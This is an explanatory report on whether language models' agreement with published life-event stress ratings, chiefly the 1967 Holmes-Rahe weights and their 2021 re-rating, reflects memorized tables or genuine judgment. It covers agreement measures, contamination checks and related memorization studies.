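# Memorized published ratings as a confound in tests of how language models judge the gravity of life events

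## Life-event scales and the problem of a published answer key

A life-event scale is a list of things that can happen to a person, such as a death in the family, a divorce, a new job or a move, with a way of scoring how much each one matters. Psychologists have used these scales since the 1960s, mostly to study whether upheaval makes people ill. Several come with norms, which are the average ratings that a sample of people gave to each item, published as reference values.

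Those norms also seem convenient for testing a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers can ask the model for a gravity judgment, a rating of how serious, stressful or disruptive each event is for the person it happens to, and compare its ratings with the human averages. But the averages have been in print for decades, so a model that agrees with them may be repeating the published table instead of judging the events.

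### How Holmes and Rahe built their scale

The best-known table comes from the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, which the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published in 1967. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The social readjustment rating scale*, trace it to an older checklist of 42 welcome and unwelcome events, to which Holmes and Rahe added Christmas. Holmes and Rahe then asked a convenience sample of 394 people (179 men and 215 women) to rate how much readjustment each event required compared with marriage, which they fixed at 500. An event that seemed to require half as much readjustment would get 250. Psychologists call this procedure magnitude estimation and the fixed item the modulus.

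Readjustment meant the amount and duration of change in a person's usual routine. The instructions told raters to ignore whether the event was desirable, and to draw on all their own experience and what they had learned about other people's. Holmes and Rahe averaged the answers for each event and divided by ten to get its weight in life change units (LCUs). Marriage, for example, has a weight of 50.

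To use the scale, a person ticks the events they experienced in the past year and adds up the weights. The death of a spouse (100), trouble with the boss (23) and a change of residence (20) come to 143. Rahe found that people who scored about 150 tended to be healthy the following year, while those who fell ill had typically scored above 300.

The weights are averages of people's opinions and were not derived from the harm each event does. Wallace and colleagues cite a review in which life events explain no more than 9 percent of the variation in illness. So a model that matches the table has matched what people think about the events, whether or not they are right.

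The 1967 raters read fuller descriptions than those on the finished scale. For example, they rated a "major change in usual type and/or amount of recreation", which the scale shortens to "change in recreation". Holmes later regretted the shortening. A model given only the short label has less information than the raters had, so its ratings should, if anything, agree slightly less with theirs.

### Later checklists and the interview method

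Many other lists followed. Howard, Zubielevitch and colleagues reviewed checklists of 9 to 320 events, some for particular populations such as older adults, in *The Broad Inventory of Specific Life Events (BISLE)*. They observed that later checklists tended to cover only traumatic or adverse events. Some lists assign no fixed weights. In the Life Experiences Survey of 1978, people mark which events happened to them and rate how good or bad the effect was, so there is no single number per event for a model to memorize.

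George Brown and Tirril Harris took a different approach in the same year with the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule. An interviewer records the circumstances of an event, and trained raters judge how severe it was in those circumstances without knowing how the person reacted.

### Why agreement alone settles little

A model can produce a rating by recall, because the published value was in its training data, or by judgment, using what it has learned about events and people in general rather than the published value. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination, and it is almost safe to assume for the 1967 table. Wallace and colleagues report that over 6,000 publications cite the scale, and psychology textbooks, including Macmillan's, reprint the weights. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025),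 a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, warns that undisclosed training data can make a model's abilities extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to evaluate. The warning covers both commercial models and models released without their training text.

A high score does little to distinguish recall from good judgment, because both predict it. Suppose a model that repeats the table is certain to reach a correlation above 0.9, and a good judge does so nine times in ten. Someone who began with even odds between the two should then put recall at about 53 percent after seeing such a result, a change of three points. A low score would be more informative, since it counts against both explanations. A model might also combine the two within a single set of answers, remembering that a spouse's death is rated 100 and marriage 50, and judging the rest.

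A model's rating of job loss can agree with the published rating for different reasons. The model may have memorized the number from the published table. It may have learned from millions of ordinary sentences in novels, advice columns and forums that people mind losing a job more than moving house. Or it may reason about a case it has not seen before, such as a woman who has just signed a lease and whose residence permit lapses when her job ends.

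Of these, only the number from the table is a confound here. It raises the score on listed events but not on unlisted ones, so the test overstates how well the model will judge new events. Absorbed opinion does carry over to unlisted events. A model that has learned how people talk about losing a job can apply some of that to losing a driving licence, which has no LCU value. It would also be odd to disqualify a model for relying on other people's views of an event, since Holmes and Rahe told their own raters to do so.

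On a stricter view, absorbed opinion also falls short of judgment. A rater who knows only what people generally say about divorce will give every divorce the same number, including one that ends ten years of violence. The interview method rests on much the same complaint about labels, and Brown and Harris wanted it to improve on human ratings. Conde and colleagues add a reason for caution about models in particular. When a study aims to find out how people rate something, people's answers are valid on their face by definition, but a model's answers may match them for reasons that nobody can inspect.

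I think the stricter view is right about what a good judge of individual cases needs, but it concerns a different failing from memorization. A model that had learned only general opinion would pass a test on new event labels but fail one on unusual circumstances, while a model that had memorized only the table would fail both.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the invented example below, two separate panels of people and two other raters, A and B, have rated the same five events from 0 to 100. The last three rows compare each column with the first panel.

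| Event | First panel | Second panel | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 90 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Divorce | 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Loss of a job | 50 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| Move to another town | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Parking fine | 10 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | – | 8 | 17 | 8 |

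The Pearson correlation shows how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. Write x for the panel's ratings and y for the rater's, with x̄ and ȳ for their averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and r runs from −1 to 1. Rater A's numbers are exactly half the first panel's plus 40, a straight line, so r is 1.

Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order. Five events make ten pairs. For each pair, check whether the rater and the panel put the same event higher, then subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements and divide by ten. Rater B puts the move above the job loss and gets the other nine pairs right, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. (Spearman's correlation, which many studies report instead, is the Pearson formula applied to ranks. For rater B it is 0.90.)

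Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two sets of values, ignoring sign. Rater A has a perfect score on both correlations but is wrong on all five events, by 17 points on average. Someone who answered 50 to everything would be off by 24 on average. A rates a parking fine at 45, nearly as disruptive as marriage is on the Holmes-Rahe scale, and A's ratings for a year of minor annoyances would add up to the score of a catastrophe.

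Human raters can also differ in how high they rate events while largely agreeing on their order. When Muhlenkamp and colleagues asked 41 people aged 65 to 84 to rate the Holmes-Rahe events, the ratings were higher than the original ones for most items, but the rank order agreed significantly. Keeping the sign of the error shows the direction of such a shift (rater A's ratings are 15 points too high on average). *Perceived Stress and Life Stressors in Adults with and without Fibromyalgia* used this method with patients and healthy adults, subtracting the published weights from people's ratings of their own stressors over the past year.

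The noise ceiling is the highest agreement any rater could reach, given how much human samples disagree with one another. The two panels correlate at 0.95. If both are equally noisy samples of the same population, a rater who knew the population's true averages would be expected to correlate with either panel at about the square root of that correlation, 0.98. Rater B's correlation of 0.94 is not far below that, and its mean error of 8 is no worse than the second panel's.

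A model that copied the first panel's figures would score 1.00 against that panel, above the ceiling, but only 0.95 against the second. In principle, these scores could reveal copying. With the real table they probably wouldn't, because averages over large samples contain little noise. Individual ratings do vary widely, with standard deviations for single events of about 21 to 33 LCUs in *A Life Events Scale for Armed Forces personnel*. But if the 1967 ratings had a similar standard deviation of 28 LCUs, the average of 394 of them would have a standard error of only 1.4. The ceiling would then be so close to 1 that scores couldn't distinguish a model that copied the ratings from one that judged the events very well.

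Ratings of individual cases leave more room for disagreement. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* reports how closely trained raters agreed with the final consensus on an event's objective threat. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.60 for deaths and 0.69 for housing events.

### Three controls

Researchers can check for memorized material by asking a model to reproduce the items, the scoring rules or the published values, as *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) did with 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. They can also reword the items and check whether the ratings change when, and only when, they should. For example, *R.U.Psycho* (2025) retells the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway tram, as an airplane crash. Or they can use held-out norms, which are human ratings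 that the model cannot have seen because they were never published or are newer than its training cutoff (the date after which the developer says no text entered the training data).

### What direct evidence there is

By October 2026, no published study had turned up that scores a language model against the Holmes-Rahe weights or the norms of a similar life-event scale. The Holmes-Rahe scale does appear in the literature on language models. For instance, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) cites the 1967 paper, but it is about detecting distress in people, not weighing events.

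The closest study is a chapter in a Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Thriving under challenges* (Kloidt, 2026). Kloidt had 81 British adults rate 20 difficult situations on ten scales from 0 to 10, including how threatened and how challenged they would feel and how much loss they would expect. She then asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the same questions about what UK adults would feel on average, and averaged its answers over 50 runs.

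The same model had drafted 60 situations, and Kloidt had picked 20 and edited most of those. The human ratings must therefore be newer than the model, so they serve as held-out norms that it could not have memorized.

| Scale | Human mean | Model mean | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 2.50 | 4.49 | 2.02 | 0.47 |
| Challenge | 5.75 | 6.69 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
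| Anticipated loss | 2.89 | 5.13 | 2.32 | 0.40 |
| Anticipated gain | 5.46 | 6.09 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Coping ability | 6.48 | 6.93 | 1.02 | 0.25 |

Of these scales, threat and anticipated loss are the closest to gravity. The model rated both about two points higher than people did and ordered the situations only roughly correctly. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the weak match on threat. The averaged threat ratings had a reliability of 0.97, so the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is the square root of that, about 0.98. The model's correlation was 0.47. For 17 of the 20 situations, it missed the human average by more than 2.5 points on at least one scale. Kloidt concludes that the model was useful for drafting situations and less reliable as a substitute for human judgment.

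So a model without an answer key reached partial agreement, but it is hard to say how much of that would carry over to bereavement or imprisonment. The situations were mostly everyday ones (a long queue at the post office, a parking fine, a speech to a large audience), and their average threat ratings ran only from 0.80 to 4.49, a narrow range in which to rank them correctly. The model has about eight billion parameters and a training cutoff of March 2023, so its errors are a poor guide to current systems. It also drafted the situations itself, which may have made them easier for it to rate than situations worded by someone else. The study included no matching run on a published scale, so it cannot show how much higher the same model would have scored with memorized ratings to draw on.

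Kloidt suggests that capturing highly threatening experiences may require either prompts that ask for rare events or established inventories, which include items such as the death of a spouse. Those inventories would supply the grave events that her list lacks, but they would also reintroduce published ratings that a model may have memorized.

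## The Holmes-Rahe weights of 1967 and the ratings of 2021

In 2021, Wallace and colleagues collected a second set of ratings for the Holmes-Rahe events, which partly addresses the problem of memorized values. The new ratings differ enough from the 1967 weights to show what a model would score if it only repeated the old numbers.

### Copies of the 1967 table

A bulletin from Michigan State University (1983) already called the table a "widely reprinted index". It left blank lines between the events so that readers could add their own and value them by comparison. Bay County, Michigan, has since posted what seems to be the same sheet on its website. Time magazine lists 39 of the 43 events online, and the Macmillan textbook lists 25. Mt. San Antonio College and the machinery maker Caterpillar both have a version called *The Holmes-Rahe Life Stress Inventory*, and both versions give marriage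 a value of "so", evidently because a scanner misread 50.

The wording of the items has changed over time, but the weights have mostly stayed the same. "Mortgage over $10,000" has a weight of 31 in the 1967 table. The weight is still 31 in Macmillan's textbook, which changes the item to "mortgage or loan for major purchase", in a teaching handout by Lakeman, which raises the sum to $50,000, and in a Time article, which describes the item as buying a house.

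Rewording the events may not get round memorization. Wallace and colleagues modernised the mortgage item to "taking on a mortgage or loan for a major purchase", which is almost exactly the textbook's phrase, so a model's training data could have included those words beside the old weight. The fuller descriptions that the 1967 raters read are no safer, since the University at Buffalo prints events in that longer form with the 1967 weights.

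Errors in the copies can help show that a model is recalling published ratings. Futility Closet's blog post *Changes* (2023) lists a "major mortgage" at 32 instead of 31. A model that answered 32 for a mortgage, 73 for divorce and 63 for imprisonment would almost certainly be recalling a copy with that error.

Other mistakes make recall harder to spot. A page by yetanotherchris, in *Stress*, has a table of "2023" values that it says Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, converted from the Wallace paper. The table lists 50 events, including identity theft, which the paper never mentions, and rates divorce at 84, while the paper rates it at 67.86. The page also credits the paper to three people who did not write it. A model trained on this page could recall its numbers accurately and still match the 2021 ratings poorly, so a poor match does not rule out recall.

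### How people rated the events in 2021

Wallace and colleagues recruited 630 adults between February and May 2021 and used the answers of 540, aged 18 to 84. Most came from Prolific, an online panel, and 87 percent were British. The researchers chose them to match the population roughly in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated the events from 0 to 100, with marriage given as 50.

The weights of the 43 events added up to 1,466 in 1967 and 1,871 in 2021, a rise of 28 percent. In the paper's table of averages, 38 events rose and four fell (the death of a spouse, divorce, sexual difficulties and a revision of personal habits). The order of the events stayed fairly similar. Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets was 0.751 overall, 0.905 for work events, 0.818 for family events and 0.638 for personal ones.

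For financial events, Wallace and colleagues found no significant association, and they suggest that economic conditions may be more volatile than social ones. But the scale has only four financial events, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match would have given a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the four are, as their names suggest, a change in financial state, the larger loan, the smaller loan and foreclosure, then only foreclosure moved relative to the others, which kept their 1967 order.

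### The score for repeating the old table

The recitation baseline is how closely a rater would agree with new human ratings by repeating an old published table. Wallace and colleagues did not calculate it. The figures below are this report's calculations from the averages in their paper.

Write x for an event's 1967 weight and y for its 2021 average. Over the 43 events, the squared deviations of x from its mean sum to 14,438, those of y sum to 12,656, and the products of the two deviations sum to 12,068. So

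r = 12,068 / √(14,438 × 12,656) = 0.89

The mean absolute error between the 1967 weights and the 2021 ratings is 10.4 points. Marriage contributes no error because its value is 50 in both surveys. Without marriage, the correlation is still 0.89 and the error is 10.6 points.

A model that scored 0.89 against the 2021 ratings would therefore have shown nothing about its judgment, since the 1967 weights score just as high. The 2021 averages have standard errors of about one point and span nearly 70 points, so the noise ceiling is above 0.99. A model that scored 0.97 would have predicted at least some of the 2021 ratings more accurately than the 1967 weights do.

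The error in points is a weaker guide. Most of the old table's error comes from its weights being too low overall, and adding 9.4 points to each would reduce the error from 10.4 to 6.2. Women in the 2021 survey gave every event a higher average rating than men did, with a mean difference of 6.6 points. A model could therefore be several points off because it copied an old table or because it answered more like one sex than the other.

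The baseline also limits how closely a present-day judge should be expected to match the 1967 table. People's ratings in 2021 correlated with it at 0.89. A model that correlates with it at 0.99 is much closer to the old weights than those people were, which suggests recall. A correlation of 0.97 would be weaker evidence, because a rater who standardized the two tables and averaged them equally would correlate at 0.97 with both. The model's correlation with the 2021 ratings therefore has to be checked too.

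A model could also match the 1967 weights very closely because it absorbed general opinion from decades of text, much of it American. Correlations can't distinguish this from recall of the published weights, but exact values might. A model could learn from general opinion that divorce is very disruptive and trouble with in-laws is a moderate nuisance, but it would be a strange coincidence if it also learned the exact weights, 73 and 29, that way.

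### Events that changed places

Three events rose by about 25 points or more, and they account for much of the disagreement between the tables. Without them, the correlation increases from 0.89 to 0.94.

| Event | 1967 weight | 2021 average | Lowest average by sex or age group in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure on a mortgage or loan | 30 | 62.4 | 55.2 (under 30) |
| Death of a close friend | 37 | 64.1 | 55.6 (men) |
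| Pregnancy | 40 | 64.7 | 60.8 (men) |

The last column matters because a model might reasonably answer more like some groups than others. Men rated the death of a friend 15 points lower than women did, and people under 30 rated foreclosure 12 points lower than people over 60. But no group's ratings were close to the 1967 weights, so answering like young people or men would not explain why a model rates foreclosure at 30 when asked about Britain in 2021.

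Pairs of events are useful as well, because the model only has to choose which one requires more readjustment and its use of the number scale drops out. The 43 events make 903 pairs, and 110 of them reversed their order between 1967 and 2021. Many of those reversals are trivial. For instance, a vacation was two points above a minor violation of the law and is now two points below it. In 29 pairs, though, the gap was at least five points both times. These are some of the clearest:

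| Higher in 1967 | Higher in 2021 | 1967 weights | 2021 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual difficulties | Foreclosure | 39 and 30 | 38 and 62 |
| Retirement | Death of a close friend | 45 and 37 | 50 and 64 |
| Marriage | Pregnancy | 50 and 40 | 50 and 65 |
| Divorce | Detention in jail | 73 and 63 | 68 and 77 |
| Trouble with in-laws | Change of residence | 29 and 20 | 31 and 43 |

If a model says that sexual difficulties take more readjustment than foreclosure, that is quite strong evidence of recall, because the 1967 table ranks them that way and hardly anything in present-day opinion does. The opposite answer is much weaker evidence of judgment, because a high rating for foreclosure could come from the 1997 table or, for a model trained on later text, from the 2023 paper. *Life changes scaling for the 1990s* (Miller and Rahe, 1997) reported average values 45 percent higher than the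 original ones, and Wallace and colleagues note that all three of the events with large increases had also risen by at least 25 points there.

The pairs also have to be judged together, because one answer in the 1967 order could be an ordinary mistake. If a model chose the 1967 order in 25 of the 29 pairs, mistakes would be a poor explanation. The pairs don't count as 29 separate tests, however, because they share events, and foreclosure alone appears in ten of them.

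The 2021 survey includes a few events that have no 1967 weight, so a language model cannot rate them by recalling the old table. All the raters judged one added item, being single and living alone, and gave it an average of 38. They could also propose and rate events of their own. Thirty people proposed mental health difficulties, with an average rating of 77, and 26 proposed the death of a pet, with an average of 72. But the people who named the death of a pet had presumably taken it hard, which may be why it was rated above the death of a close friend. Only the item about living alone has an average from the whole sample, and one event is too few for a good test.

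### Fitting both tables at once

A researcher could also use all 43 events together and ask how much each table contributes to a model's ratings. This means fitting an equation of the form

model's rating = a + b × (1967 weight) + c × (2021 average) + error

by least squares, that is, choosing a, b and c to make the squared errors as small as possible. A model that only repeated the old table would give b close to 1 and c close to 0. A model that judged the events as people did in 2021 would give the reverse.

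Because the two tables are so alike, only the events on which they disagree help to separate their effects on the model's ratings. Where both rate an event high, a high rating from the model fits either source. The usual measure of this overlap is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), which is how many times larger the variance of b or c is than if the tables were uncorrelated. With r at 0.89, the factor is 4.9, and the margins of error on b and c are about 2.2 times as wide.

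With only 43 events, that is a serious loss. If a model's ratings scattered around the fitted equation with a standard deviation of 10 points and b came out at 0.5, the 95 percent interval for b would run from about 0.13 to 0.87, so the old table might have influenced the ratings slightly or supplied most of them.

The inflation factor is as low as 4.9 largely because of the three events with big rises. If a researcher removed them, perhaps because of worries about the 1997 table, it would rise to about 8. Remembered weights and old opinions would also both raise b, so the regression can't separate them. I would treat the regression as a supplement to the reversed pairs, which show more plainly which events the answer depends on.

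### Whether the new wording changed the ratings

Wallace and colleagues reworded 12 of the events, so their survey also gives some evidence of how people respond to rewording. "Being fired from work" became "losing your job (redundancy, dismissal, etc.)", "death of spouse" became "death of a spouse or life partner", and "pregnancy" gained a note that it included being the father. They intended the rewordings to preserve meaning, and such changes should leave people's ratings the same.

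To check whether rewording had affected the ratings, Wallace and colleagues compared how far each event's rating had moved since 1967. The median rise was 10.2 points for the reworded events and 8.8 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Bayes factor was 0.35, which means the results were about 2.9 times as likely if rewording made no difference as if it made one. By the usual conventions this is weak evidence, and they classify it as anecdotal.

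The comparison is also indirect. No one in the survey rated the old wording, so the test compares reworded events with other events whose wording didn't change. Pregnancy, for example, rose by 25 points, and the average alone doesn't show whether the mention of fathers contributed. It probably didn't contribute much, since pregnancy had already risen by as much in 1997. Giving half the sample the old wording and half the new would have measured the effect of rewording directly.

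The list of 12 reworded events also has a small flaw, because it omits foreclosure, which became "foreclosure/repossession on mortgage or loan" in the 2021 table. "Repossession" is the everyday British word and may well have made the event more vivid to British raters, and this event's rating rose the most. Counting it as reworded would change the medians to 11.1 and 8.3 and double the gap between the two groups, but the gap would still be small compared with the spread within each.

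So the survey gives some reason to think that people's ratings stay about the same when the wording is modernised in this way, as a rewording test of a model has to assume. It doesn't show how much the rating of any one event should shift. If a model rated "losing your job" six points higher or lower than "being fired from work", we couldn't tell from these data whether people would do the same.

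### Other differences between the surveys

Changes in what people think certainly don't explain the whole gap between 1967 and 2021, although the recitation baseline assumes they do. Holmes and Rahe asked Americans, while most of the 2021 sample were British, so a model that answers as an American might be right to stay closer to the 1967 weights on mortgages or jail. The 2021 survey also took place during the Covid pandemic. Seventeen people proposed the illness or its restrictions as an extra event, so the pandemic was evidently on their minds when they rated holidays and social activities.

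Raters in 1967 could go as high as they liked, but in 2021 the maximum was 100. The death of a spouse could have kept its old weight of 100 only if every rater had chosen the maximum. Its fall to 87 is therefore little evidence that people's view of widowhood changed, and a model that answers on a 0 to 100 scale should show the same fall. The correlation doesn't depend much on this event and is 0.88 without it.

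The anchor is a subtler problem, because marriage is fixed at 50 whatever people think of it. Wallace and colleagues take the general rise in ratings to mean that adults find these events more taxing now than in 1967. The rise could equally mean that getting married has become less of an upheaval, for example because more couples already live together, which would make other events seem larger by comparison.

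I doubt that the overall level of the ratings tells us much, because earlier re-ratings moved in opposite directions. Values rose in Miller and Rahe's survey, but Wallace and colleagues describe a survey by Scully and others in which they fell when 200 people in Florida were given the original instructions. A different anchor would tend to raise or lower all the events together, so it should affect their order less. For that reason, I put more trust in foreclosure overtaking sexual difficulties than in the average rise of 9.4 points.

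### Famous and obscure tables

If recall explains a model's agreement with the 1967 table, the model should do worse on tables that hardly anyone has copied. A researcher could compare its scores on a famous table and an obscure one. A much lower score on the obscure table would suggest that memory raised the score on the famous one.

*Life stress as a determinant of emotional well-being*, by Morote Rios, Hjemdal and colleagues (2014), contains a suitable obscure table. To develop a Spanish-language checklist for Peru, the researchers took 28 events from the Holmes-Rahe scale and its revisions and asked 46 Peruvian adults to rate, on a three-point scale, how important each was as a stressful event in adult life. The paper gives average ratings for 18 of the events. The death of a spouse or partner came first at 2.98, followed by detention at 2.91 and surviving a disaster at 2.80.

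A lower score on this table wouldn't necessarily reflect a lack of memorized ratings, because the table is harder to match for other reasons. Its 18 averages all fall between 2.35 and 2.98, so small errors can reorder them. The sample is also small. Morote Rios and colleagues report an inter-rater reliability of 0.80, and if that figure describes the averages, the noise ceiling is about √0.80, or 0.89. A model could therefore score 0.99 on the famous table and 0.89 on the obscure one while judging the Peruvian events as well as anyone could.

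The article is free to read online, so its averages may be in a model's training data even if few people have copied them. A model trained without the article could still draw on the 1967 weights, because 14 of the 18 events have a counterpart in the Holmes-Rahe table. Over those 14, the 1967 weights correlate with the Peruvian averages at 0.74 (again calculated from the printed figures). The contrast between the two tables therefore understates what a model can gain from memory, unless the researcher looks at the events on which the tables differ. Divorce is the best of these, because it has the second-highest weight in the 1967 table but the Peruvian raters put it 14th, below a car accident and being fired.

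## Checks for memorized questionnaires and data tables

Comparing a famous table with an obscure one can give only indirect evidence of recall. Asking a model to reproduce the published material is a more direct check. Researchers have done this with psychological questionnaires and with the data tables that programmers use to practise prediction.

### Five tasks on four questionnaires

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Jongwook Han and colleagues gave 21 models five tasks using material from four questionnaires: the Big Five Inventory (44 items about personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (40 items about personal values), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

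In the rebuilding task, the model receives a questionnaire's name and an item's number and must write out the item. An embedding model then converts both the answer and the real item into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so identical texts score 1.

The keyword task removes the most informative word from an item, and the model has to supply that word. For example, it would have to complete "I see myself as someone who is" with "reserved".

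The other three tasks concern scoring. The model has to match each item to the trait it measures, choosing from a list. It has to state how many points each answer option earns, accounting for items such as "reserved", where agreeing lowers the extraversion score. Finally, it has to pick the answer that earns a given score.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
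| Rebuild an item from its number (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Supply the keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41 for the weakest models, depending on the questionnaire |
| Match items to traits (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for random choice among five traits |
| Score the options (mean error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for random scores from 1 to 5 |
| Hit a target score (mean error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for random answers from 1 to 5 |

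(F1 runs from 0 to 1. It falls both when a model assigns the wrong items to a trait and when it misses the right ones.)

Han and colleagues conclude that popular questionnaires show strong contamination. Their evidence is convincing for a few models but not for the average one, because the average similarity of 0.31 is no better than a bare definition of the trait would get. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the definition is always of the right trait, while a model has to work out the trait from an item number. The task is also a poor test of memory, because a model that had memorized all 44 sentences without their numbers would do badly.

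GPT-5 clearly remembered the Big Five Inventory. When another model graded the rebuilt items from 1 to 6, GPT-5's averaged 5.74, while 17 of the 21 models averaged about 2 or less. But GPT-5 averaged only 2.12 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so recall of one published scale doesn't establish recall of another.

The keyword task has no clean baseline, because nobody has a comparable model that never saw the questionnaires. Han and colleagues instead used the 10th percentile of their own 21 models, and they warn that even low-scoring models may have seen the items. The rest of the sentence also helps a model guess the keyword. The success rate was highest on the values questionnaire (0.57, against 0.34 for the more widely cited Big Five Inventory). Its items are short portraits of people, which may contain more clues. Testing models on newly written items in the same style would show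 how often they can succeed by guessing alone.

Matching items to traits hardly tests memory, because anyone who understands the words can see that an item about being reserved belongs with extraversion. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models matched items with an average F1 of 0.95, although their average similarity in the rebuilding task was 0.17, well below the 0.30 for a definition. Understanding explains that combination better than memory does. The equivalent for life events would be sorting them into work, family and money, which a model could do perfectly without having seen the Holmes-Rahe table.

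A model could work out the points for each option in the same way, particularly as the prompt includes a reminder to reverse the scale where necessary. Failure is also ambiguous. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, had a mean error of 2.25 on the Big Five Inventory, which is worse than random scoring. Reversing every item's scale would give an error of 2.4, so the model may have numbered the options backwards.

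None of the tasks requires the models to give a published average, and the study didn't test whether remembering a questionnaire changed the models' answers to it. The best evidence on that question comes from data tables.

### Reciting data tables

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on eleven data tables. Six had been freely available online for years, including one of Titanic passengers and one of patients tested for diabetes. The other five were newer, or people could get them only by registering or by assembling the data themselves.

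The four recall tests rely on each table being a text file with one row per line. In the header test, the model receives the opening rows and must continue the file word for word. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file. In the feature completion test, the model receives a random row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a passenger's name, and must supply it. The first token test requires only the first fragment of the next row and compares the model's success rate with what statistical prediction could achieve.

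GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 random rows of the Titanic table and 125 of 136 rows of a table of iris flowers. In the diabetes table, it correctly filled in a measurement with three decimal places 243 times out of 250. Medical knowledge would not produce those decimals, so these results are about as strong as evidence of memorization can be. Memorization is harder to show for the weights of life events because a good judge can come close to them without having seen them.

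Even with data tables, a few correct answers can be accidental. GPT-4 correctly completed two of 250 rows in a table of credit records, but the table contains many duplicate rows filled with the same number.

A model may also have memorized only part of a table. GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of all six public tables, but on two of them, about incomes and Californian housing, it completed none of 250 random rows. In an earlier paper, also called *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) suggest that the opening rows are easier to complete because programmers often print them in notebooks they post online. The top of the Holmes-Rahe table is probably also reproduced more often than the rest, since an article about stress is more likely to mention the death of a spouse and divorce than Christmas. A model that can recite the first five events may therefore be unable to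 recite the other 38.

### Altering the tables

Bordt and colleagues then gave the models 20 solved examples and asked them to predict an outcome for a new row, such as whether a passenger survived. They repeated the test with altered versions of each table. In one version, they changed digits by about 1 percent and replaced names and other identifiers. In another, they also reworded the column names ("BMI" became "Body mass index"), rounded the numbers and left out where the data came from. These changes should hardly affect how predictable the outcome is.

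The results below are for GPT-4. The last four tables are ones for which the recall tests found no sign of memorization.

| Table | Random rows completed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, digits and names changed | Accuracy, also reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 222 of 250 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Iris | 125 of 136 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | 79 of 250 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
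| Adult Income | 0 of 250 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ACS Income | 0 of 25 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ACS Travel | 0 of 25 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Intensive care | 0 of 25 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| FICO credit records | 2 of 250 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

GPT-4's average accuracy fell by about six points on the five public tables between the original and fully reworded versions, but rose by about one point on the other four. General confusion over format changes therefore can't explain the fall on the public tables.

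The Titanic table accounts for much of the effect. When only digits and names changed, accuracy fell by an average of 4 points across the five public tables, but by 1.5 points across the other four. GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, by 17 points on the original Titanic table and by one point on the reworded version. Testing only the original would have led someone to badly overestimate how well GPT-4 predicts.

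The diabetes result is the most useful for life-event scales. GPT-4 had memorized much of this table, yet it predicted the diagnosis no better than logistic regression did (0.74 against 0.78), and altering the data made almost no difference. Memorizing the table apparently did little to help it predict the diagnoses recorded there. One possible reason is that the recall tests presented the data as lines of the original file, while the prediction task presented each row as a sentence, with phrases like "Glucose = 148", which may not have prompted recall of the memorized line.

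Share prices gave the opposite result. GPT-4 received an index's values for the previous 20 days and had to predict the next one. For the NASDAQ index, its typical error was 0.07 percent in 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30 percent in 2022, which the data did not cover. Repeating the previous day's value would have given a slightly smaller error in 2022, 1.20 percent. GPT-4 therefore appeared to forecast well only when it could have memorized the prices.

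Bordt and colleagues also tried removing the column names and rescaling the numbers so that their meaning was unrecognizable. On ACS Income, a table built from 2022 census data, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57. GPT-4 had not memorized that table, so the drop suggests that it had been using general knowledge about education, jobs and pay. Using such knowledge to rate life events counts as judgment, which a control for recall should leave intact. Researchers can't make the same change to a life event, because removing its description would leave only its number on the list.

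### Tests on newer models

Bordt and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they repeated the prediction tasks with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, two open models released in 2024. Except for the iris data, the open models they tested had mostly memorized the opening rows of tables, not whole tables. Llama and Gemma scored only 0.81 on the original Titanic table, and altering the data lowered their scores by one or two points.

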